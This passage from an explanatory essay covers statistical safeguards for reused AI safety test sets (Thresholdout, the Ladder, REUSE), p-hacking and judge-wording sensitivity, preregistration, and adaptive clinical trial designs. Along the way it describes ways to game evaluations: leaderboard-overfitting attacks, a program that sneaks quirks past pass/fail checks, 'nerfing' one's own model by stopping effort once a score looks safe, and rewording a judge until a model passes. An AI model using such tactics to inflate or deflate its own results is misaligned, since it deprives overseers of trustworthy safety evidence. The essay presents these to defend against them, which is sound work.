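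A margin of 59 points is no guarantee. Staff who read a model's failures by hand, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5.2 Thinking, have at least as much information about the flagged items as the last row assumes.

These margins are upper limits, and actual inflation may be far smaller. With ten exact scores, the margin is 19 points, but the coin-toss vote inflates the score by only about 2. The theory gives the largest error that nobody can rule out without knowing how the developer used the feedback. This is arguably the right standard for a safety claim, since outsiders rarely know how the feedback was used.

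A developer learns less about the test from replies that are nearly always the same. Suppose a developer asks 100 yes-or-no questions, each asking "is something wrong with this result?", and the evaluator stops answering after the second yes. Only 5,051 sequences of replies are possible, so the replies carry about 12 bits instead of 100, and the margin falls from 19 points to about 8. Dwork and colleagues call this scheme SparseValidate. Several later methods also count the possible sequences of replies.

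### Noise and thresholds

Evaluators can also add noise to the feedback using *differential privacy*, which researchers developed to publish statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. A procedure is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. The same property protects a test, because a developer cannot tailor a model to particular items if no single item has a noticeable effect on the feedback.

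Dwork and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, anything computed from a differentially private output is also differentially private, so the developer's next question is too, however the developer chooses it. Second, a question chosen in a differentially private way has, with high probability, nearly the same average on the test items as in the population. Adding independent noise to every score lets the number of questions grow roughly as the square of the number of items, whereas exact scores allow only proportional growth. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) tightened these bounds and extended them to many more kinds of statistics.

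The reusable holdout (a *holdout* is a sealed test set) uses noise more sparingly. Its algorithm, which Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, handles each question the same way.

1. The developer submits a question, such as how well a new model scores.
2. The algorithm computes the score on the development set and on the sealed test set.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold of, say, 4 points, blurred by random noise, the algorithm returns the development score.
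4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the sealed score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The developer could already compute the development score, so from a reply under step 3 they learn only that the two scores roughly agree. They learn more when the scores disagree, and the budget limits how often that can happen. The developer can ask exponentially many questions as long as there are fewer than about *n*² disagreements. A one-sided version counts a disagreement against the budget only when the development score looks better than the sealed score. That would suit a safety test, where the error to limit is clearing an unsafe system.

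Dwork and colleagues tried the method on 20,000 generated records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. No classifier can truly beat 50% on such data. They split the records into a development half and a sealed half. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and exceeded a minimum size in both, then built a classifier in which the 500 strongest voted on each label. With ordinary reuse of the sealed half, the classifier scored over 63% on both halves but 50% on new data. The sealed half's score was inflated too because the analyst had used that half to choose attributes.

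When the analyst consulted the sealed half only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the overfitting almost disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the method had not prevented overfitting merely by blocking every discovery.

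However, the experiment used much less noise than the proof requires. The published theorem requires about 5.5 million sealed items to guarantee accuracy within 5 points on 100 questions, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement. The authors say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method resists one natural way of overfitting, but with these settings the method is not guaranteed to resist others.

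### Coarse feedback

In the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the organiser fixes a step, such as 2 points, and doesn't need to add noise to the scores. If a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than the step, the organiser reports its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the organiser reports the previous best score again.

This deprives the coin-toss attack of most of its feedback. Each time a random sheet sets a new best, the chance that a later one will beat it falls by a constant factor, so only about log *k* of the *k* sheets give the attacker new information. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden labels using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ordinary leaderboard's scores soon drifted from the true ones, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce among that many random sheets.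 They also reran a real contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The contest had seen little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

The proof again counts possible records. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a step of η only about 1/η times, so a short list of the improvements and when they happened describes the whole history. With a well-chosen step, the error grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrant uses.

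The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. It gives the same reply to a submission that is slightly better than the best, equally good or much worse. That hardly matters in a contest, but a developer could not use the Ladder to find out whether a new model is less safe than the last one.

The Ladder's theorem also requires a very large test. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, 100 submissions fixed in advance need about 1,660 items. If the submissions are adaptive, using 1,660 fresh items for each takes 166,000, while the Ladder's theorem requires about 280,000. The Ladder needs fewer items than fresh tests only beyond about 170 submissions. A developer with 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite that Kaur examined, could use the Ladder and might well benefit, but couldn't cite the theorem as proof that a score is accurate to within 5 points.

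The Ladder is weaker still when one entrant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items required then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company is in the same position if its teams each get their own feedback and then share it. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a new attack on earlier versions of the Ladder and a randomised version that resists it better.

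### Limits that no method escapes

Some error is unavoidable even with questions fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt prove that no way of estimating the best score among *k* submissions can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, prove that no efficient algorithm with a hidden sample of *n* items can keep giving valid answers to more than about *n*³ adaptive questions, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In their proof, an attacker uses about *n*² questions to identify one item in the sample, leaves that item out of later questions and starts on the next. Once only a handful of items remain unknown, the algorithm is in effect working from a tiny sample, and the attacker can easily find a question that it gets wrong. The attacker encrypts parts of the questions so that the algorithm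 cannot learn about the population from them. If each item has enough attributes, the *n*³ limit applies even to inefficient algorithms. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowers the limit for efficient algorithms to about *n*², which is roughly the number of valid answers that adding noise achieves.

With 1,000 items, *n*² is a million questions, more than any safety team will ask. These theorems rule out a test set that lasts forever, but a developer with ten rounds and 1,000 prompts will face the wide margins in the tables long before reaching a million questions.

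### Counting every possible history

The newest method, REUSE, applies the counting argument to AI systems that improve themselves. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a loop in which a program proposes changes to an AI system, tests them on a fixed set of tasks and adopts those that do better. A worthless change can pass because the best of several candidates is often the luckiest, because a lucky result becomes more likely over many rounds, or because earlier results on the same tasks influence later candidates. Standard corrections for multiple testing handle the first two problems but not the third.

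Under REUSE, the program that proposes changes may use the development set freely. In each round it submits up to *K* candidates, and REUSE compares each with the current system on the sealed tasks. REUSE returns to the program only which candidate, if any, replaces the current system, and never a score.

The comparison uses only the tasks on which the two systems get different results. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it wins each of those tasks with probability at most one half. So the *p*-value is the chance of getting at least as many heads as the candidate has wins when tossing a fair coin once for each of those tasks. REUSE promotes a candidate if its *p*-value is small enough.

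How small depends on how many histories could have led to this point. Suppose that *p* promotions have happened before round *t*. They could have fallen in any *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates. Given the development data and the program's random choices, each such history determines the next candidates without any further reference to the sealed tasks. The candidates along every imaginable history therefore count as fixed in advance, and the real history is one of them. REUSE divides its total error budget α among them all, so that each comparison receives

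δ(*t*, *p*) = α / [ *t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1) ],

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose *p* rounds out of *t* − 1. The first two factors make the shares for all rounds and all numbers of promotions add up to no more than α. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the entire run is then a real improvement on the population of tasks.

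In round 10, after three earlier promotions, with one candidate per round and an α of 5%, the factors are 110, 20, 84 and 1. Their product is 184,800, so the comparison's share of α is 0.05/184,800, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. With eight candidates per round, it would be 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

REUSE sets aside part of each share, half by default, to estimate the size of the improvement. If the two systems differ on 100 tasks, an ordinary test at the 5% level passes a candidate that wins 59 of them, while REUSE requires 76 in the example with one candidate. By the paper's approximate formula, the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect at that point is about 4 points with 2,000 tasks and 1.8 points with 10,000, if the systems differ on a tenth of all tasks.

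Sun and colleagues show that much of this strictness is necessary, at least for a broad class of similar rules. They construct a program that adds a random quirk to each real improvement and tunes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the quirk happens to suit the sealed tasks. Each promotion therefore reveals a quirk that suits them. After enough promotions, the program combines these quirks into one candidate, which passes with no real improvement. This is the same method as the coin-toss vote, carried out using only pass-or-fail decisions. To stop it, the required evidence has to rise with the number of earlier promotions about as fast as it does in REUSE.

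### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of forest plots, where the task is to predict from a plot's terrain and soil whether it has a particular type of tree cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine-learning program. The team did 60 runs of 200 rounds each, 30 with a sealed set of 2,000 records and 30 with a sealed set of 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if it did not improve results on another 50,000 records that no method used.

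They compared REUSE with seven other rules, four of which appear here. *Best-of-K* promotes whichever candidate most improves the score on the sealed set. *Elite* does the same but draws its starting points from the four best systems so far. The *PACE-style* rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the *Bonferroni-style* rule splits that 5% evenly across the 1,600 possible comparisons in a run.

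| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 records | True final improvement | False promotions, 10,000 records | True final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 59 | 6.85 points |
| PACE-style | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

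The worst rule, Elite with 2,000 records, made false promotions 20.7% of the time. REUSE made none at either size, and its systems ended up about as good as the best of the others.

Yet the Bonferroni-style rule made no false promotions either, although it ignores the effect of earlier results on later candidates. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting histories prevented any errors. With 2,000 records, REUSE made more promotions than that rule (3.2 per run against 1.3) and ended far ahead. With 10,000, it made fewer (5.9 against 6.5) and still ended slightly ahead. The reason seems to be how REUSE used the sealed set. Its program built up a draft on the development set and submitted it only when the development results were strong, so a single promotion could carry several changes. In ten additional runs with 2,000 records, it used the sealed set an average of 4.3 times per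 run. Sun and colleagues also made a variant that used the sealed set in every round. It averaged 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 records and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule at both sizes. A safety team could use its own sealed set rarely, whatever correction it applies.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the sealed test is useful. The team deliberately weakened the development screen so that poor candidates would reach the sealed set. In ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement and accepted 47 others. Without the sealed test, the same procedure made six false promotions.

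Thirty runs without a false promotion can alone rule out only failure rates above about 10% of runs, so the 5% guarantee depends on the proof. REUSE also computes a lower bound on the total improvement. This bound was very cautious, averaging 0.74 points in the ten additional runs, where the true improvement averaged 6.38.

The harm from unprotected reuse was also modest. Even under Elite, the sealed set overstated the final improvement by only about half a point. Studies of public benchmarks have often found less damage than the worst case allows. But the program in this experiment was trying to improve a classifier, and nothing pushed it to exploit the test.

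The experiment covers a single task with no safety content, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. A safety version would need a different comparison. REUSE certifies that each system is better than the one before, but a model whose rate of harmful answers falls from 10% to 9% may still be far too unsafe to release. An evaluator would have to replace the null hypothesis "no better than the current model" with "harmful answers exceed the permitted rate", but the argument about histories would stay the same.

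### What a safety suite may not satisfy

All these guarantees assume that someone drew the test items independently from a defined population. Covertype, the forest dataset, meets this condition because researchers sampled it at random from a large pool. People who build safety suites usually write prompts, collect known attacks or generate variations on a template, and nobody can say which population the result represents. A guarantee from such a suite applies to the prompts the model will meet only as far as they resemble the test prompts. Variations on a template also widen the margins. If prompts were as closely related as in Kaur's example with groups of ten, every margin in this section would be nearly 40% wider.

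REUSE also requires that the sealed items be independent of the system at the start. A suite made of prompts that broke the previous model violates this requirement. Some of those failures happened by chance, so a new model that is no safer will tend to fail on fewer of the prompts and look like an improvement. This error biases the evaluation towards clearing unsafe models, and it can arise even if the evaluators never reuse an item.

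The other major assumption is that the developer learns nothing about the sealed items except through the permitted feedback. A developer can violate this assumption without intending to cheat, for example when the people who wrote the items also help to train the model, or when published items end up in the training data. Even one list of failed items can do serious damage, because for a suite of 1,000 items it can carry as much information as 1,000 rounds of pass-or-fail feedback.

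This is a problem for anyone who wants to repair a test. Under the theory, an evaluator may change the grader between rounds, since a new grader is just a new question, but only if whoever designs the change has seen nothing beyond the permitted feedback. Staff can't identify a faulty grader from passes and fails alone. They have to read the answers, and once they do, those items belong to the development set. On this view, OpenAI was free to reread GPT-5.2 Thinking's flagged answers and correct the grader, but it should then have judged the model on prompts that nobody involved had seen.

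## The view that flexible choices mislead even when only one analysis is run

The theory of reused data covers what people learn in one round and carry into the next, but a team can also mislead itself within a single round, on fresh data, while running only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) made this argument about published psychology experiments in *The garden of forking paths*, and it applies to any test that lets testers make choices after they see the results.

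### Other data, other analysis

The 5% error rate of a standard test refers to imagined repetitions of the study with new data, so it depends on what the researchers would have done with that data as well as what they did.

Gelman and Loken write *y* for the data and φ for all the choices that go into a test, such as which records to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researchers fix φ before seeing the data, the test is *T*(*y*; φ) and the 5% false-positive rate holds. If they try many versions and report the best, which is called fishing or *p-hacking*, everyone agrees that the rate no longer holds. Gelman and Loken are concerned with a less obvious case, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the researchers run only one test but the data influence which one. The *forking paths* are the analyses they would have run if the data had been different.

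Suppose a safety suite has four independent sets of prompts, and an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing on any one of them. A team that tests all four and reports the best result will clear an unsafe model with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. A second team reads the transcripts first, finds real flaws in three of the sets, and runs its single test on the fourth. If people notice flaws mainly where a model did badly, this team may always end up with the set on which the model did best. It would then also have an 18.5% chance of clearing an unsafe model. If it had looked for flaws without seeing the model's answers, the chance would have stayed at 5%.

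One of Gelman and Loken's examples closely resembles dropping faulty test items. A study linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. In its American sample, the result was not significant until the researchers removed two survey questions that fitted poorly with the rest. The removal may have been sensible, but it depended on the data. Two other studies, published by different teams in the same journal in the same year, examined how women's behaviour changes with fertility. One counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Either team could have defended the other's choice if its own data had favoured it.

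Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to question anyone who quotes a *p*-value about analyses they never ran, because a *p*-value is already a claim about data that never occurred.

A researcher might also concede the point but say that the study still found what it reported. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but think the researcher must then give up the claim of statistical significance and argue from all the evidence, including what people knew before the study. OpenAI's staff could defend GPT-5.2 Thinking's pass this way, but they could not give an error rate for it.

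### From 5% to 61%

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much researchers' ordinary choices can raise the rate of false positives. For each scenario, they simulated 15,000 experiments comparing two groups of 20 people with no real difference between them, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level. The last column of the table below gives a rough counterpart of each choice in a safety test.

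| Freedom in the simulation | False positives | Counterpart in a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Everything fixed in advance |
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Which judge model scores the answers |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% | When to stop sampling |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% | Which kinds of item to treat separately or drop as faulty |
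| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | Which prompts to report |
| All four | 60.7% | All four |

None of the four freedoms looks alarming on its own, but together they make a false positive more likely than not. A stricter significance level helps, but at the 1% level the four combined still produce false positives 21.5% of the time.

The percentages don't transfer directly to AI evaluations. The figure for two outcome measures assumes a correlation of 0.5 between them, and two judges that nearly always agreed would leave less room for choice. The simulation also assumes that the researcher finds a significant analysis whenever one exists. A team that picks one analysis by looking at the data will sometimes miss it, so 61% is an upper limit on the false-positive rate that these four freedoms could produce for such a team.

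Stopping rules need particular attention because breaking them feels harmless. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results to decide when to stop collecting data. A simulated researcher who started with 10 people per group, tested after each addition, and stopped when the result was significant or each group reached 50 got a false positive 22% of the time.

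The three psychologists also ran a real experiment. Using legitimate statistics, they found that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song. Their first write-up didn't mention that they had also used a third song, asked about a dozen other questions and checked for significance after about every ten participants, or that the effect disappeared unless they adjusted for the age of the participants' fathers.

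### The same freedoms with language models

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Xinran Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence on judges. Zhang collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in the public benchmark HarmBench. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labeled every answer under 12 instructions that were worded differently but defined harm in the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording alone, with the instructions' structure and style held constant, changed this share by up to 20 percentage points. Wordings that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" tended to give higher rates than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

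Suppose the pass mark were a harmful-answer rate of at most 10%.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Wordings under which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |

For three of the six models, whether the model passes depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. After seeing Kimi K2.5 fail, a team could reread the instructions, find them a little too strict, rewrite them in good faith, and then see the model pass.

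All 12 wordings were used to score the same answers, so the gap between their results is a systematic difference between instructions. Adding more prompts would not remove it, even with 400,000 requests.

Two findings make this less worrying. Large differences between models remain when the wording changes, which fits Gelman and Loken's view that forking paths do the most harm when effects are small and measurements are noisy. Most of the variation also came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between wordings. It varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, and not at all for harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which wording was right.

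Changing the judge model probably adds more variation, but Zhang's figures can't be used to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 rated 14.2% of answers harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GLM-5 received only the wordings that also made Sonnet stricter.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared a judge model with a cruder program that looks for keywords typical of refusals. Using the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. The study also posed the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to think, models scored 19.6 points better in the open-ended form. GPT-5.2 came first in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The two formats also need different scoring methods, so the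 gap reflects the whole procedure and not just the wording of the questions.

Even settings that nobody thinks of as choices can matter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave small models further training on harmless data five times, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices). In the most extreme case, one Llama model then complied with 73% or 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Each seed produced a different model, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the models. But repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, and the team thinks a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's conclusion.

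*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 ways such choices can distort results. "Subset hacking" means narrowing a benchmark until one's own model wins, and "prompt hacking" means picking the best prompting strategy afterwards. A "golden seed" is the luckiest of many training runs. "Harness hacking" means picking the software that runs the test in the same way as the prompt. The choice of software alone once lowered a Llama model's score on a general-knowledge test by about 30%. The paper shows that these practices can happen but does not estimate how common they are.

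Their catalogue mostly concerns people who want high scores. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer usually wants a low score, so the practice to watch for is what they call "nerfing", which normally means putting too little effort into a rival's prompts. A developer could nerf its own model by stopping work on the prompts once the score looked safe.

Cost used to limit this kind of search. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that a psychologist has to recruit and pay people for each new variation, while an AI researcher can run one in seconds for pennies. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number would sway language models' estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models from these results, report that all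 three showed a human-like bias, and appear to have checked the result thoroughly.

### Registering the plan

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, the tests and the analysis before seeing the data. It turns φ(*y*) back into φ. For a safety test, the record would have to cover everything the previous examples left open: the exact model version, every prompt, the judge and its instructions, the number of prompts, the pass mark, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers. The last item is easy to forget because it is a choice about data processing, but Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, sees little difference between such choices and choices about analysis, since both create forks.

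Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried before they registered. A team may have good reasons for testing 15 versions of a prompt, but readers should know that it did, because the registered version may be the one that happened to give the expected result.

Psychologists who register a plan have no data yet, but anyone can query a released language model, adjust the prompts until they get the answer they want, and only then register. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers finish their procedure on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model to be released.

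They tried this on two tasks in which any finding had to be false. In one, a language model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI, and they assumed that AI had written none of them. In the other, it judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the later day half the time. The team ran 11 configurations, differing in prompts and settings, on 14 existing models. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. They registered their own protocol on 25 March 2026 and then tested six models released afterwards.

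Across all the models, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) in the review task failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. On Grok 4.20, the first model released after registration, six of the seven configurations that had hacked its predecessor stopped working. When the researcher chose the configuration strategically, for instance by registering whichever had given the most extreme result, at least 60% of hacks still failed. The protocol also detected real effects about as well as repeating the test on the same model did.

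As a baseline, 44 of 184 usable runs (24%) crossed the threshold in the published results for the diary task. After a hack, the next model crossed it 27% of the time. A configuration chosen because it had worked was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next model, and the protocol depends on this. In the review task, some advantage did carry over: the rate was 26% after a hack and 12% overall. The remaining risk in both tasks is well above 5%, partly because the thresholds are lenient. A standard significance test on 100 diary pairs would require 59%, which only two runs reached. Most of these "hacks" were therefore small shifts that were not statistically significant, and the study provides little evidence about whether large ones carry over.

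Waiting for a newer model would not be enough, because four of the six later models could still be hacked by at least one configuration. The protection comes from committing to one configuration in advance. The median wait from a random date to the next model release in the study's set was only about ten days.

Thomas and colleagues use the language model as a measuring instrument, but an evaluator could apply the same idea to the model being tested. A developer would finish revising its test suite on current models and register it before anyone had access to the next one. Because developers test unfinished versions of their own models, they would have to register the suite before the first of those versions, not just before release.

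### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Gelman has said that running one preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution. Gelman and Loken recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons together where new data are hard to get. In a *multiverse analysis*, which follows the same idea, researchers list every defensible option at each step, run all the combinations and publish all the results. A plot of these results sorted by size is called a *specification curve*.

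Gringras did this for *scaffolds*, the software that wraps a model and organises its work. One scaffold splits a question into parts and has the model answer them separately. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, and the drop was significant under all 18 combinations in the main analysis. Another adds a second copy of the model as a critic. It lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but in a wider exploratory set of 384 combinations, 74.2% showed a significant improvement. Someone who published only one of those combinations could have reported harm or benefit, and readers would have had no sign that the result depended on the analysis.

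A simpler version is to report only what a reader needs to undo a choice. Simmons and colleagues want anyone who drops observations to report the result with those observations included. For a safety test, that means publishing the score before and after removing faulty items or doing a hand review. Simmons and colleagues rejected stricter significance levels as an alternative because nobody can tell how many flexible choices contributed to a given result. They also thought posting the raw data was not enough, since few readers would reanalyse it.

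Thomas and colleagues object that a multiverse analysis also involves flexible choices. Researchers choose which combinations count as reasonable, and agreement among hand-picked analyses puts no limit on the error across all the others. This is right, and it is a reason to register the list of analyses before seeing results. A simple rule for a safety test is then to clear a model only if it passes under every analysis on the list. Suppose one of these analyses is valid and would clear an unsafe model 5% of the time. An unsafe model must pass that analysis to be cleared, so the chance of false clearance is at most 5%, however many others are on the list. The rule also causes more needless delay. Under Zhang's 12 wordings and a 10% limit, only MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 would pass.

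### Objections to fixing a plan

Gelman and Loken doubt that preregistration suits most of their own work, because they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. AI evaluators are in a similar position when a model fails in a way that nobody had imagined, because a plan written beforehand could not have included a test for that failure.

Their answer is to do the study twice, exploring freely the first time and following a registered plan the second. They cite a team that found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception and then repeated its own experiment before publishing. If the first estimate had been right, the repeat had a better than 99% chance of succeeding. It failed, with a *p*-value of 0.59. (Designers of adaptive clinical trials have another answer, which is to write the permitted changes into the plan.)

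The objection is also weaker in safety testing, where the error to limit is clearing an unsafe model. An evaluator who unexpectedly finds a new danger can hold the model back immediately, regardless of the plan. The evaluator needs a new, registered test only when a discovery would help clear the model.

A second criticism is that registering a bad test doesn't make it a good one. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration neither ensures statistical rigour nor is necessary for it, and that strict adherence can lock researchers into a faulty plan. In Gringras's study, for example, the items registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to ask about facts, such as whether the model uses a mechanism called self-attention, and so did not test a safety property. Even a rigorous study that followed the plan exactly would not have measured sycophancy.

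Defenders of preregistration can accept all of this. Preregistration limits the effect of choices made after seeing results, but it was never meant to check whether a test measures the right thing. When researchers revise a faulty test, it also provides a public record of the change. For example, Gringras registered an addendum with new sycophancy items, kept the old ones as a comparison task with no safety content, and reported both.

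The most damaging evidence concerns how researchers use preregistration in practice. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that all but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found somewhat better behaviour, but only 28% of papers either kept to their plans or disclosed every change. Fear may be part of the reason. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage their credibility, and 17% of those who had preregistered said that it had.

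According to both reviews, departing from a registered plan can improve a study, and the harm comes from hiding the departure. Gringras's log discloses that the study replaced its registered statistical model, added a sixth AI model and excluded 2,696 of 62,808 records, about 2,000 of them because the wrong version of Gemini had answered. It also discloses that a follow-up experiment reused items that its registered plan had said would be new. Readers may rightly think less of that follow-up, but the log lets them judge each change for themselves.

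Software can make departures from the plan harder to hide in AI research than in psychology, because the whole test is a set of files. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) stored the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in one file and computed a digital fingerprint of it before collecting any data. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint and triggers an error. If the criteria prove faulty, Zhang issues a new version with its own fingerprint, marks the results that depend on it and leaves the original in place. Two judge models score every answer, and a person reviews their disagreements if these exceed 25% of cases. This rule applies whether or not the model passed, but it can't catch mistakes that both judges make.

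A fingerprint proves that nobody changed the file after a certain date, but someone could still have run the test before then, or the team could have registered ten plans and published the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that some registries block near-duplicate plans and that others make every plan public after a set period. Both measures depend on developers using a public registry.

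## The view that revision is sound if it is planned: lessons from adaptive clinical trials

Gelman and Loken would have researchers explore freely in one study and confirm what they find in another. Drug companies can rarely do that late in development, when one trial may take thousands of patients and several years. So statisticians and regulators have worked out how a trial can change course halfway and still support a claim. Before it starts, the people running it write down what may change and how the final analysis will allow for that. A trial with such a plan has an *adaptive design*. (The word is narrower here than in the theory of reused data, since an adaptive design permits only the choices that its plan provides for.)

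AI evaluators have reason to look at these trials because the incentives are much the same. The company that pays for a trial, called the *sponsor*, wants the drug to pass, and patients suffer if a useless or harmful drug passes.

The main American document is *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. A newer text, E20, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies from many countries agree on common rules. The ICH endorsed E20 for public comment in June 2025, and the FDA published it as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). In the summer of 2026 E20 was still a draft, and the FDA listed it as not for implementation. The text the ICH adopted at its meeting that June was an annex on good clinical practice, according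 to *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026).

### Changes that the plan allows

The FDA's 2019 guidance describes several adaptive trials. PARADIGM-HF compared a new treatment for heart failure with an older drug, enalapril. Its plan included three early looks at the results, after a third, a half and two-thirds of the expected deaths and hospital stays. The trial stopped after the third look because the results for the new treatment had crossed a boundary set beforehand. A trial of a vaccine against human papillomavirus began with three dose formulations and continued with one in its second stage. A trial of Eliprodil, a drug for severe head injury, grew from 400 patients to 450 after a planned check of how patients were doing overall.

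Under E20, the sponsor of such a trial has to specify the number and timing of the early looks (*interim analyses*), what may change, the anticipated rule for changing it, the method of the final analysis and the steps that keep interim results confidential. The sponsor may have good reason to depart from the anticipated rule. Suppose a trial will drop one of two doses halfway, and the plan is to keep the more effective one. At the interim analysis the two work equally well, but the higher dose shows an unexpected safety problem. The sensible choice is to keep the lower dose, although the rule didn't mention safety. Regulators therefore recommend final analyses that remain valid even if the sponsor departs from the anticipated rule, and they want the plan to list the factors that might justify a departure. If the analysis is valid only when everyone follows the rule, the plan has to state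 that.

An adaptive trial's plan can leave some room in how the trial changes, but it must fix how the evidence will be evaluated. A safety team could do the same. Even though it can't know which test items will prove faulty, it can decide in advance who will judge them, by what standard, and how results from before and after a replacement will count toward the verdict.

The Eliprodil check was safer than most because the analysts pooled all the patients, whether they were on the drug or placebo. The FDA calls this a *non-comparative* analysis. People who can't tell which group is doing better can't easily change the trial to favor the drug. By contrast, OpenAI's staff knew that GPT-5.2 Thinking had produced the answers they were rereading, and that the grader had marked them as failures. A more careful review would mix flagged and unflagged answers from several models, remove the labels,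 and ask readers to judge each answer, which could still show that the grader was at fault.

The mixing is necessary because everyone in a trial with only one group knows which treatment produced the results. The FDA therefore treats every look at the accumulating results of such a trial as comparative. The same reasoning applies to a safety test of a single model, which also has only one group.

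### What each early look costs

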